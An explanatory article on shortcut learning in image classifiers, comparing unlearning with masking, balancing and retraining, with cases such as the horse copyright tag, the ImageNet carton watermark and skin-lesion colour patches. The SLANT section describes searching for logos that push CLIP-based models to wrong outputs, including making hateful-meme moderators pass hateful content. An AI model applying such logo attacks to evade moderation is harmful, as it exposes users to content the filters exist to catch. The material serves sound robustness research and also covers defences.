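# Removing a logo shortcut from a trained image classifier: unlearning compared with masking and retraining

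## What a logo shortcut is and the ways to remove it

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Its developers supply labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the predicted labels match the supplied ones. The network can learn to use anything that tends to accompany a label, including marks unrelated to the object, such as a maker's emblem, a watermark, a date stamp or a coloured sticker. An incidental mark like this, which does not determine the correct label, is a *cue*. A classifier's learned reliance on a cue to predict a label is a *shortcut*, a concept that *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) set out at length. For example, one much-cited classifier identified horses by a copyright tag on the photographs.

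A developer who discovers a shortcut after training can fix the data and retrain, or try to repair the existing network. Machine unlearning is a type of repair that tries to make a trained network forget chosen images. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of unlearning with masking and retraining on a real brand logo, so the evidence has to come from similar cases, such as coloured patches in medical photographs or marks pasted onto pictures of birds.

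In an invented example, a training set has 10,000 photographs in ten classes of 1,000, one of which is "crate". A shipping company's emblem appears on 400 of the crates and on 4 of the 9,000 other pictures. "Crate" is the *target class*, the class that the cue accompanies in the training data and that the classifier predicts when the cue is present. The 404 pictures with the emblem are *tagged images* and the other 9,596 are *clean images*. Crates make up 10% of all the pictures, 99% (400/404) of the tagged images and 6% (600/9,596) of the clean ones. The emblem is therefore very strong evidence of a crate, but its absence is only weak evidence against one. A network trained on these pictures still has to learn what crates look like, because 600 of the crates carry no emblem. The shortcut is more likely to cause errors on other objects, such as a barrel with the emblem on it that the classifier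 labels "crate".

### Why ordinary training rewards the cue

Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training set, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the prediction for picture i, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is a penalty for the mismatch. Suppose 4 pictures in 10,000 are tagged but don't show a crate. A classifier that calls every tagged picture a crate and gets everything else right is wrong about all 4, yet its accuracy is 99.96%. *Worst-group accuracy* reveals this failure because it is the lowest accuracy in any group when the pictures are grouped by combination of label and cue.

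In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network trained the usual way reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% in the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including those 56, so there was almost no training error left to push it away from using the background.

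If tagged images of other classes are scarce, a developer can make some by adding the cue to test images of those classes. A *cue-insertion test* does this and measures how far the predictions shift to the target class. If the network classifies 2 of 100 barrel images as crates before the emblem is added and 70 afterwards, the emblem caused the increase, since nothing else in the images changed.

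None of this yet explains why training should pick up the emblem at all. Planks and corners settle the label for all 1,000 crates, and the emblem helps with only 400. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, worked through this puzzle in a linear model. Each of their examples is a list of 300 numbers,

x = [B·z, y, δ],

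where y is the label (+1 or −1), z is a cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time, B = 10 is a factor that makes the cue loud, and δ is 298 numbers of pure noise. The second entry gives the answer away perfectly. Even so, a model trained on 1,000 such examples scored 100% on them and under 40% on test data in which the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

On data like these, gradient descent on the standard cross-entropy loss moves towards the smallest weights that still classify every training example correctly by a fixed margin. Because the cue is multiplied by ten, it needs a weight of only 0.1 to produce a score of 1, while the perfect feature needs a weight of 1. The solution with the smallest weights therefore relies on the cue, and uses the individual noise in the examples that the cue gets wrong to fit them. Puli and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough cue,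 a large enough B and enough noise dimensions, the cue contributes more to the score than the perfect feature does.

An emblem plausibly has a large B because its shape and colours are the same every time, while crates vary with angle, light and wear. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) gave networks several cues that predicted the label equally well, and the networks tended to rely on simple ones such as colour.

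LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse the full training of a small nonlinear network. The real signal in their data is the relation between two coordinates, neither of which is informative alone, and the cue is a single coordinate. The network learns the cue first, exponentially fast. Once it has a comfortable margin on most examples, learning slows and the real signal stays suppressed. Their theorem covers an extreme case, in which the share of examples that contradict the cue shrinks towards zero. For a constant share, their evidence is only preliminary, but it suggests that the network eventually learns the real signal too, in separate neurons, while keeping the cue. The crate set, with its 600 clean crates, looks closer to this milder case. If so, the network already recognises crates, and the correction only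 has to remove the emblem's influence.

### Changing the data and training again

*Delete-and-retrain* means training from scratch without the images that create the shortcut. Deleting the 400 tagged crates leaves 4 emblems, all on other classes, and the probability of "crate" given an emblem falls from 99% to zero. The network could then learn to treat the emblem as evidence against "crate", though four images may be too few to teach it that. Deletion also removes 400 usable photographs of crates, which reduces the class's share of the data from 10% to 6%. Deleting the other four tagged images as well would leave no emblems in the training data, so nothing in the data would determine how the network responds to one.

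In *mask-and-retrain*, the developer covers or paints out the emblem in all 404 tagged images and trains a new classifier from scratch. This keeps every image, including all 1,000 crates. However, the masks can become a new shortcut. A grey box over each emblem would appear on 400 crates and 4 other objects, so a box would predict "crate" with 99% probability, just as the emblem did. To avoid this, the fill has to blend in, or the boxes have to appear equally often in every class.

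Even a clean removal can lower accuracy. For linear models, *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) proves that no condition on the true parameters guarantees that removing the spurious feature will reduce error. A developer who masks the emblem usually accepts this risk because she expects the classifier to be given images with emblems on things other than crates.

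*Balance-and-retrain* does the opposite, making the emblem equally common in every class. Pasting the emblem onto other pictures until 40% of each class carries it gives 4,000 tagged images, 400 of them crates, so the probability that a tagged image shows a crate returns to the base rate of 10%. The network still sees the emblem often, but the emblem no longer helps it predict the class. Unlike masking, this trains the network to ignore the emblem when it is present.

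Balancing is also possible without editing a single picture. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define a jointly balanced distribution by giving each image the weight

P(Y)·P(Z) / P(Y,Z),

with Y the label and Z the cue. For a tagged crate that is 0.1 × 0.0404 / 0.04, or about 0.1. For a tagged picture of anything else, with the nine other classes lumped together, it is 0.9 × 0.0404 / 0.0004, or about 91. Four photographs would then carry the weight of 364, and a network could simply memorise them. Discarding tagged crates until the proportions come right is no better, since nearly all 400 would have to go. *When More is Less* (2023) found this cost in practice with data pooled from several hospitals, where the hospital was the cue. In 47 cases extra data had hurt performance, and balancing improved matters in 45 of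 them. In 61 cases extra data had helped, and there balancing did harm in 26, probably because it threw examples away.

Schrouff and colleagues also tested joint balancing on handwritten digits. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, and a strip of red or blue noise across the top of each image served as the cue. After training on data where strip and label mostly went together, worst-group accuracy was 38% on test data without that association. Balancing raised it to 84%, and the strip's colour was no longer recoverable from the network's internal representation. When they added a green cross as a second cue but balanced the data only for the strip, worst-group accuracy was 56%. In another variant, the strip's colour depended partly on the digit itself, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero. The green cross result is more worrying for logos, because an emblem usually appears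 alongside other cues. If the company also paints its crates blue, a classifier trained on data balanced only for the emblem can still use the paint colour.

### Forgetting images and ending reliance on a feature

*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain training images had not been used, without retraining it from scratch. Those images form the *forget set*, and the rest form the *retain set*. Most methods continue training for a while with a changed objective, such as increasing the error on the forget set. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies a few of these methods to cues in vision models. The usual aim, as stated in *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), is for the unlearned model to perform about as well as one produced by delete-and-retrain, which means training from scratch on the retain set.

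That target comes from privacy, where a developer has to remove the influence of someone's photographs at their request. Correcting a shortcut is a different task. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argue that the meaning of "forgetting" depends on the application. For privacy, they want the error on the forget set to match the error after retraining, because an unusually high error on an image can reveal that it was once in the data. For removing biases, they want the error to be as high as possible, so that the model never predicts the labels those images had.

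The second criterion, maximal error, is wrong for the crates. It suits images whose labels reflect something undesirable, but a tagged crate is still a crate, and a corrected classifier should still recognize it by its planks. A method that achieved maximal error on the 400 tagged crates might well have taught the network to treat the emblem as evidence against "crate", in which case the network would still be relying on the emblem.

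Meeting the privacy criterion doesn't guarantee that the shortcut is gone either. Suppose the developer finds 300 of the 400 tagged crates and an ideal method erases every trace of them. The remaining data still hold 100 tagged crates and only 4 other tagged images, so 96% of the images with an emblem show crates and the shortcut is almost untouched. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) separates correcting a model from protecting privacy for this reason. In the corrective setting, success is measured by accuracy on the affected inputs, and retraining on the retain set is no longer the gold standard if bad images remain in it. The paper's test cases involve wrong labels, so they also differ from the crates, where every label is right and only the association misleads.

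A model can stop relying on a feature without forgetting any image. *Don't Forget Too Much* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines feature unlearning as making a model perform as though it had never seen a given feature in the training data. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) describes a narrower target, the learned relation between a label and an attribute. This target fits a logo best, because it does no harm for the network to detect the logo as long as the logo no longer changes the prediction to "crate".

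A forget set lists images but does not specify which of their features the network will lose. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a standard unlearning method to try to erase a whole class from networks that had learned it largely through a cue such as a water background. The networks instead lost much of the background shortcut, and their accuracy on untypical images of that class rose. This would help someone trying to correct a shortcut, but it was unintended, and the same method may leave the shortcut in place in another network.

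The correct model may also contain something the faulty one never learned. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) constructs a data set in which a cue predicts every label, while a small fraction ε of the examples cancels out the real signal. Training on everything yields a model that uses the cue. Retraining without that fraction, the forget set, yields one that uses the real signal, which is absent from the original model. Unlearning by randomly relabelling the forget set does not produce this change, even with further training on the retain set. The cue's strength relative to the real signal settles at (1−ε)/2ε, about 50 when ε is 1%, whereas under retraining it goes to zero. Gradient ascent, which raises the error on the forget set, does produce the change but can take nearly as long as retraining. The construction does not model the crate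 set, because all its examples carry the cue and the deleted ones are those with a contrary signal. It is still relevant to any classifier that recognises its target class poorly because it has relied on the logo.

In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) removed 100 classes from large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million images. Several unlearning methods came close to the accuracy of a network retrained without those classes, but every unlearned network's internal representations were still more similar to the original network's than to the retrained network's.

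### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Which images are tagged | Where the cue lies | Training data | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-and-retrain | All tagged images of the target class | Not needed | Retain set | A full training run |
| Mask-and-retrain | All tagged images | Position and outline in each | All images | A full run, plus editing |
| Balance-and-retrain, by weighting | A yes or no for every image | Not needed | All images | A full run |
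| Balance-and-retrain, by pasting | Roughly what share of the target class | Not needed, given a clean copy of the mark | All images | A full run, plus editing |
| Unlearning a forget set | The forget set | Not needed | Forget set, usually the retain set too | A fraction of a run, before tuning |

A logo is a fairly easy case for the methods in the first two columns, since it looks much the same everywhere and a detector can search for it. Feature unlearning is more demanding, because Xu and colleagues need either an annotation of the feature for each image or an interpretability technique that isolates the feature inside the network.

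The last column shows how much faster unlearning is than retraining, which is the main reason to use it. Cadet and colleagues divide the retraining time by the unlearning time, so a value below 1 means that unlearning is slower. The time saved hardly matters for 10,000 photographs and a small network, but it grows with the size of the model and the data set. The ratio leaves out the time spent searching for good settings. In their benchmark of 18 methods, Cadet and colleagues gave each method 300 trial runs per combination of data set and network, and scored the trials partly by closeness to a retrained model. A developer who uses unlearning because retraining is impractical has no retrained model to tune against.

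## Watermarks and brand logos that trained classifiers rely on

All of these remedies work only if someone has noticed the shortcut, which high test accuracy can hide. Researchers usually find it by tracing which parts of an image produced a prediction, or by altering images and checking whether the predictions change.

### The copyright tag on horse photographs

Pascal VOC 2007 contains 9,963 photographs labelled for 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. Researchers used the collection for years without noticing the tags, until Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two classifiers on it in *Analyzing Classifiers*. One was a deep network trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further) on Pascal VOC. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures edges in many small patches, summarises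 the measurements statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. Their average precision on horses was similar, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

To see which pixels had produced each score, Bach and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the output and distributes the score backwards through the model, one layer at a time:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

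Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i in the layer below contributed to it. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit whose relevance is 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the original score, and plotting them gives a heatmap. The relevance was on the horse in the network's heatmaps, but nearly all of it was on the tag in the bottom-left corner in the Fisher vector model's.

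Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse. These individual examples show that the tag can decide a prediction, but not how often it does. Heatmaps averaged over the horse class suggest that it happened often, because the relevance was concentrated in the same corner.

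Lapuschkin and colleagues point to the Fisher vector model's design to explain why it picked up the tag and the deep network did not. The Fisher vector model summarises eight regions of the image separately, so a mark that always sits in the same corner always reaches the linear model through the same few inputs. The network had also already learned from ImageNet what zebras and sorrel horses look like, so the tag was less useful for classifying them. Deep networks can still pick up the tag, however. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports a heatmap with high relevance on the tag for VGG-16, a different deep network trained on the same photographs.

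Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, shrinks the heatmaps of a class to a common size and groups similar ones, and a person then inspects the groups. For the Fisher vector model's horse class, it produced four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, one on show-jumping hurdles, and two on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for landscape. With the same method, the researchers found a shortcut in the deep network that they had missed when inspecting its heatmaps by hand. Preprocessing had padded the images' edges to make them square, and the network used this padding, which was mostly plain blue on aeroplane pictures, to recognise aeroplanes.

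### The carton watermark and ImageNet-W

The horse tag was a flaw in a small collection and mainly affected an outdated type of model, but *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark shortcut in almost every modern image classifier tested. Many training images of the ImageNet class "carton" have Chinese writing across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there. Heatmaps of ResNet-50, a widely used network, showed that it relied on that area to predict "carton". None of the carton images in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, and ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of images overall. Unlike the horse test data, this validation set could reveal the shortcut, though a low score on one class out of 1,000 is easy to overlook.

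Li and colleagues present the watermark as their discovery. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, also credit Anders and colleagues, whose *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applied spectral relevance analysis to ImageNet. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), the carton photographs often have a web address or timestamp in the bottom-right corner, but it is unlikely to have become a shortcut because standard preprocessing crops the picture to its centre.

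To measure the effect, Li and colleagues laid a transparent watermark over the centre of every ImageNet validation image and called the resulting test set ImageNet-W. The watermark is the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times. This word appears in none of the factory names, so any effect comes from the presence of such writing, not its content. The team tested 19 models on ImageNet-W, including versions of CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learns to match images with captions from the web, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a carton", without any training on the classes themselves.

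| Model | Training images | Accuracy without watermark | Accuracy lost with watermark | Accuracy gained on cartons | Rise in average probability of "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 26.7 points | 40 points | 7.56 points |
| RegNet-32gf | ImageNet | 80.8% | 14.1 | 32 | 3.74 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | 6.2 | 34 | 0.82 |
| ViT-H/14 (MAE) | ImageNet | 86.9% | 3.5 | 30 | 0.43 |
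| ViT-H/14 (SWAG, fine-tuned) | 3.6 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | 88.5% | 3.1 | 18 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/14 (CLIP) | 400 million captioned web images | 76.5% | 4.4 | 12 | 0.01 |
| ViT-H/14 (CLIP) | 2 billion captioned web images | 77.9% | 3.6 | 16 | 0.03 |

The 19 models lost an average of 10.7 points. Larger models lost much less than ResNet-50, and each version of ViT-H/14, which has about 630 million weights, lost between 3 and 5 points. However, size alone did little to reduce the watermark's effect on the carton class. Among models trained only on ImageNet, the watermark raised carton accuracy by 30 points or more in all but one case, regardless of size. Among models with additional training data, it raised carton accuracy by 8 to 24 points. The class has just 50 validation images, so a 4-point difference amounts to two images.

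The last column is the closest to a cue-insertion test, because nearly all the images it averages over show something other than a carton. For ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose about a hundredfold, from 0.07% to 7.6%. That rise is small compared with the loss of 26.7 points, so many of the lost images probably went to classes other than "carton". For CLIP, "carton" explains practically none of the loss, some of which may come from the writing obscuring the object. Li and colleagues conclude that all the models rely on the watermark, but for CLIP the evidence comes from pictures that do show cartons. The watermark seems to help CLIP recognise a carton it would otherwise be unsure of, but not to make it label a goldfish as a carton, as it does with weaker models.

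Bykov and colleagues compared Chinese characters with other text as a control. They added random seven-character strings in Chinese, Latin or Hindi script, or in digits, to 998 ImageNet images. They then measured how reliably each of the 1,000 class scores in each of 20 networks separated marked from unmarked images. The scores that responded most to the other scripts belonged to classes that naturally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket", but Chinese characters also raised the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, an older network, 285 classes were sensitive to Chinese characters. A score can separate the two sets reliably even if it changes very little, so the number of sensitive classes doesn't show how many predictions the watermark changes.

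The watermark also appears on images outside the carton class, so a forget set made up only of watermarked cartons would leave other watermarked images, such as those of safes, in the training data. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) found that several classes in VGG-16 share the filters that respond to the watermark on pictures of safes. Switching off the 20 most relevant filters weakened the prediction of "safe" but usually did not overturn it, so the network had also learned something about safes themselves.

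Remedies aimed at a different cue can make a model rely more on the watermark. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, to stop it relying on texture, gained 52 points on cartons from the watermark, while the ordinary version gained 40. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, because suppressing one shortcut strengthens another. CutMix, a general-purpose technique that pastes a piece of one training image into another and mixes their labels accordingly, reduced the gain to 22 points. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) attributes the Whac-A-Mole effect to correcting only some of the shortcuts in the data.

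### SLANT and masking at prediction time

Li and colleagues began with a watermark they had noticed in one class. In *SLANT*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) instead chose a prediction and searched for logos that produce it. They studied vision-language models (models that handle images and text together), mostly CLIP and systems built on it.

They first needed a supply of logos. From CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web images, they kept the 1% that CLIP rated most similar to descriptions of logos. This left about 87,000 images. In a sample of 200 that they checked by hand, 2% were not logos. The search then runs as follows for a target class T, such as "traffic light":

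1. Paste one logo into the top-left corner of every image in a test collection D.
2. Run the model M on the altered images and compute the logo's spurious score.
3. Repeat for every logo in the bank, sort the logos by score and keep the top 50.
4. Have a person discard logos that really depict T, which took under two minutes per target.

The spurious score is the rate at which the model predicts T once the logo is there:

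Spurious(a) = (1/|D|) Σₓ P(M(f(x)) = T)

where f(x) is image x with logo a pasted on. The formula doesn't subtract the rate before pasting. That makes no difference to the ranking, because every logo goes onto the same images, but a high score by itself doesn't prove that the logo had an effect.

Qraitem and colleagues tested the logos they found on three tasks, pasting one to four into the corners of each picture. The first task was detecting hateful memes, with "harmless" as the target, though the logos had no visible connection with harmlessness. With more logos, the three CLIP-based moderation systems became less accurate. Two fell almost to 50%, the accuracy of guessing, and ended up catching almost no hateful memes.

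On ImageNet, they looked for logos that made CLIP predict "traffic light", "parachute", "iPod" or "starfish". The logos lowered overall accuracy. They also lowered precision on the target class, sometimes to nearly zero, because CLIP gave that label to so many other objects. For "iPod", the search repeatedly returned the Apple logo. For "traffic light", it returned logos in the colours of a traffic light.

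The third task asked the models to choose between opposite descriptions of people in photographs, such as "greedy" and "generous". With more logos, CLIP chose the negative description nearly 100% of the time on two datasets of faces. A single logo raised the rate of "greedy" by about 40 points in one comparison and the rate of "cruel" by almost 60. An Adidas logo was among those that led to "greedy". Logos that changed CLIP's choices also changed those of LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images.

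Random logos from the same bank had little effect on any of the tasks, so covering a corner of the picture doesn't explain these results. The comparison also suggests that most logos are harmless. The search picks the most extreme 50 out of 87,000, which is appropriate for someone worried about an attacker, who only needs to be able to query the model. It is little help in estimating how often an ordinary logo misleads the model. A high score also doesn't show where the association came from. The Apple logo presumably appeared with iPods in CLIP's training images, as the emblem does with the crates. A green, yellow and red logo may never have appeared with a traffic light and may simply look like one, in which case there are no tagged images to forget.

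SLANT includes two defences that work at prediction time and leave the model's weights unchanged. Cropping averages the model's scores over five crops of the image, from the four corners and the centre, and their mirror images, so a logo in one corner affects only some of the scores. Masking uses OWLv2, which detects objects from a written description, to locate logos, then covers them with black boxes.

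Masking and cropping each worked better in some cases. Masking was better on memes, because cropping cut off text the model needed and made it worse at detecting hateful memes even when there were no logos. Cropping was generally better on ImageNet, where the object often fills a small part of the picture. On faces, the two did about equally well with CLIP, though the better method varied by adjective. Cropping was better on faces with LLaVA. In some cases performance stayed well below its level without logos.

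Unlike mask-and-retrain, masking at prediction time needs no access to the training data. But the detector has to run on every new image, and any logo it misses affects the prediction as much as it would without masking, because the model itself hasn't changed.

### Searching all of ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for shortcuts without deciding in advance what kind of cue to look for. For each class, they weighted the features in the network's last hidden layer by their importance to that class, then computed the directions in which the class's training images varied most. These directions tend to pick out subgroups of images. One direction for "hummingbird" corresponded to pictures with a bird feeder, which was fully visible in about 15% of that class's training images.

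They then altered a plain grey image to strengthen one direction at a time. If the result showed a feeder and no bird, yet the network confidently labelled it "hummingbird", the feeder was a likely shortcut. A researcher reviewed ten such directions per class, at about 45 seconds a class, and a second person checked the ones marked as suspicious. They found 322 features in 230 classes. Examples include graffiti for "freight car" and the printed label for "hard disc", which is closer to a logo.

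To test other classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 real photographs for each of 100 features, showing the feature without the object. For bird feeders, for example, the score is the probability that a classifier rates a photograph of a hummingbird as more likely to be a hummingbird than a photograph of just the feeder. A perfect classifier scores 1. ConvNeXt-L, a large modern network, averaged 0.80 over the 100 features when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.91 when first trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Many cues, including bird feeders, are separate classes in that version, so the network is trained to distinguish them from the objects they appear with. The test is deliberately hard, because a photograph was included only if at least two of four reference classifiers had mislabelled it.

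More recent work supports the general finding. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed small pieces of ImageNet pictures one at a time and measured how the predictions changed. They found that vision transformers (ViT in the table) relied on irrelevant details, and that how much they did so depended heavily on the training method, even when the architecture was the same. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tested 18 versions of CLIP on pictures with altered backgrounds, not logos. One standard version lost an average of 24 points of accuracy when objects from 33 classes appeared in front of new backgrounds. The figures for the carton watermark and for SLANT's logos come from models of 2024 or earlier, so the newest models may behave differently.

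### Whether anyone can list the tagged images

Unlearning needs a forget set, which is much easier to assemble in some cases than in others. For the horses, someone could look through all the pictures and note the ones with a tag in an hour or two. ImageNet's carton class has at most 1,300 training images, so finding the watermarked ones is also manageable, and text-detection software could search the other classes for Chinese writing.

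Discarding the training images that contain a cue is harder when the cue, unlike a logo, has no fixed appearance. Neuhaus and colleagues considered doing this for their 322 features, but judged it infeasible and edited the trained networks instead. Discarding the images would have meant relabelling all 230 affected classes, which could be close to 300,000 images. Sorting each class by how strongly its images express the feature would speed up the work, but a person would still have to check many of them.

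With web-scale pretraining there is usually no such list. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection of up to 2 billion captioned images used to train some versions of CLIP. In principle, someone could run a detector over all of it. OpenAI has not released the 400 million images behind the original CLIP, so outsiders cannot search those. CLIP also has no "carton" class during training. The user supplies the class as a phrase at prediction time, and the caption of a relevant training image might say "box", "packaging" or nothing about the object. For classes such as "greedy" or "harmless", it is unclear which tagged images would belong to the target class.

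This also affects developers who train on small, carefully checked datasets, because most of them start from a pretrained network. Bykov and colleagues report earlier evidence that sensitivity to watermarks survives fine-tuning on other data. A classifier can therefore respond to a watermark that appears in none of the developer's own images, so she has nothing to put in the forget set. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, lists correcting shortcuts in models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned as an open problem. Pretraining can also protect against a shortcut, as it apparently did for the deep network on the horse photographs. Because it can have either effect, a developer has to test for the cue even when her own data don't contain it.

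## Coloured patches in skin-lesion photographs: masking the data and retraining

Doctors photograph moles and other skin lesions through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier. Many photographs in the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) also show a coloured elliptical patch used to calibrate the colours. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) uses 21,804 photographs from the archive. The patches appear in 8,973 of the 19,298 photographs of benign lesions and in none of the 2,506 of malignant ones. "Benign" is therefore the target class, and a classifier that relies on the patches could miss a cancer. Like a logo, a patch is small, artificial and easy to recognise, so the researchers could paint it out of the training data and retrain the classifier. Their result is a useful standard for judging unlearning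 on this kind of cue.

The researchers took a pretrained VGG-16 and trained only its last few layers on 80% of the images, keeping the rest for testing. They classified a lesion as malignant if the network's predicted probability of malignancy was above 0.4. They then trained a second classifier in the same way on the masked images, so "retraining" in this study means training only the last few layers.

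For the cue-insertion test, the researchers cut patches out of benign pictures and pasted them into malignant test pictures. They excluded 131 of the 492 malignant pictures because the patch covered part of the lesion, and used the other 361. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier detects, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it classifies as benign.

| Test images | Measure | Original classifier | Retrained after masking |
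|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, before inserting a patch | Sensitivity | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, with a patch inserted | Sensitivity | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| All malignant | Sensitivity | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| Benign, clean | Specificity | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Benign, with their own patch | Specificity | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, with the patch painted out | Specificity | 78.8% | 99.3% |

Inserting a patch lowered the original classifier's sensitivity by 69.5 points and the retrained classifier's by 32.7 points. Masking and retraining therefore removed only about half of the effect, and an unlearning method that removed half would have done about as well.

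On clean images, the retrained classifier detected slightly fewer malignant lesions and recognised slightly more benign ones. A small change in the 0.4 threshold could produce the same trade-off, so these figures don't show that masking made the classifier worse overall.

The remaining loss is surprising, because masking should have left no patches in the training data. Nauta and colleagues checked whether the pasted patches had covered useful skin by painting artificial skin over the same areas instead. The large drops disappeared, so the patches were responsible. They suggest that patches had become so unfamiliar to the classifier that its predictions were unreliable. But unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why inserting a patch moved the prediction towards "benign" in 93% of the images. Another possible cause is that remnants of badly masked patches stayed in the training data. Pasting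 patches onto malignant training images, as in balance-and-retrain, would have trained the classifier to ignore them, but Nauta and colleagues didn't test this.

### Finding, outlining and filling the cue

Mask-and-retrain has five steps:

1. Find every training image that contains the cue.
2. Outline the cue in each one. The outline gives a mask, which marks the pixels to replace.
3. Fill in those pixels.
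4. Train a new classifier on the edited images.
5. Repeat the cue-insertion test, and check accuracy on clean images.

Nauta and colleagues avoided most of the work in the first two steps by reusing masks that Laura Rieger and colleagues had published. An algorithm had made these masks by dividing each image into small regions of similar colour and selecting those that differed most from average skin. This works for brightly coloured patches, but some masks missed the patches' edges. A program that fills a hole from its surroundings can spread the leftover colour inwards and restore the patch, so the researchers widened every mask by a few pixels.

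Less distinctive marks need far more manual work. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) checked all 25,331 images in the ISIC 2019 collection and found ink marks in 621, rulers in 3,445 and dark corners in 9,187. They traced the ink by hand with a brush tool and fitted a circle to each picture with dark corners. Three reviewers checked the ink masks and two checked the dark-corner masks. For hair and rulers, a segmentation network drafted the masks and annotators corrected them where necessary. In earlier tests that network had classified 98% of pixels correctly, but mostly because few pixels belong to a hair or a ruler. The Jaccard index of its masks, which is the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the total area they cover, was 0.65. If the two masks are equally large, the predicted mask misses about a fifth of the mark.

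A developer can also label some images by hand and train a detector to label the rest. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, labelled seven kinds of artefact in 2,594 ISIC images and trained a detector for each. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the artefact scores higher than one without it, which is 50% by chance. The patch detector reached 98.2%, and 97.9% when a black box hid 90% of the picture. The ruler detector also reached 98.2% on ISIC, but only 70.3% on photographs from a teaching atlas. A detector that works on one source may miss many artefacts in another.

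Heatmaps can provide masks without any labels, but they can also carry the shortcut into the edited data. *CAMEO* (2026) uses heatmaps to outline skin lesions before generating new training images. The heatmaps repeatedly highlighted a ruler in the upper-right corner, which would have ended up in the masks and then in every generated image. *CAMEO* therefore sets the heatmap to zero in the top 30% and right-hand 40% of the picture, which only works for a cue that is always in the same place.

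Even a few missed cues are a problem, as when the developer found only 300 of the 400 tagged crates. The network has fewer examples to learn the association from, but the association is almost as strong as before. In the ISIC data, for example, every missed patch is on a benign lesion.

For the third step, Nauta and colleagues used an inpainting network, which predicts plausible pixels for a hole in a picture. The network had been trained on celebrity faces, so they trained it further on skin images that had no patches, placing random elliptical holes near the image edges. They stopped after 25 passes through the data because of limited computing power, and think that longer training might have given better fills. Retraining the classifier took only ten passes, since most of its layers stayed fixed. Fully training a large network would take much more computation.

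Newer tools make it easier to outline a mark and fill in the area it covered. *Corner Cases* (2025) removed objects from ImageNet pictures with Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines objects, and LaMa, an inpainting network. The backgrounds still contained cues that helped a classifier predict the label. Removing a mark can likewise leave behind other cues that appear with it.

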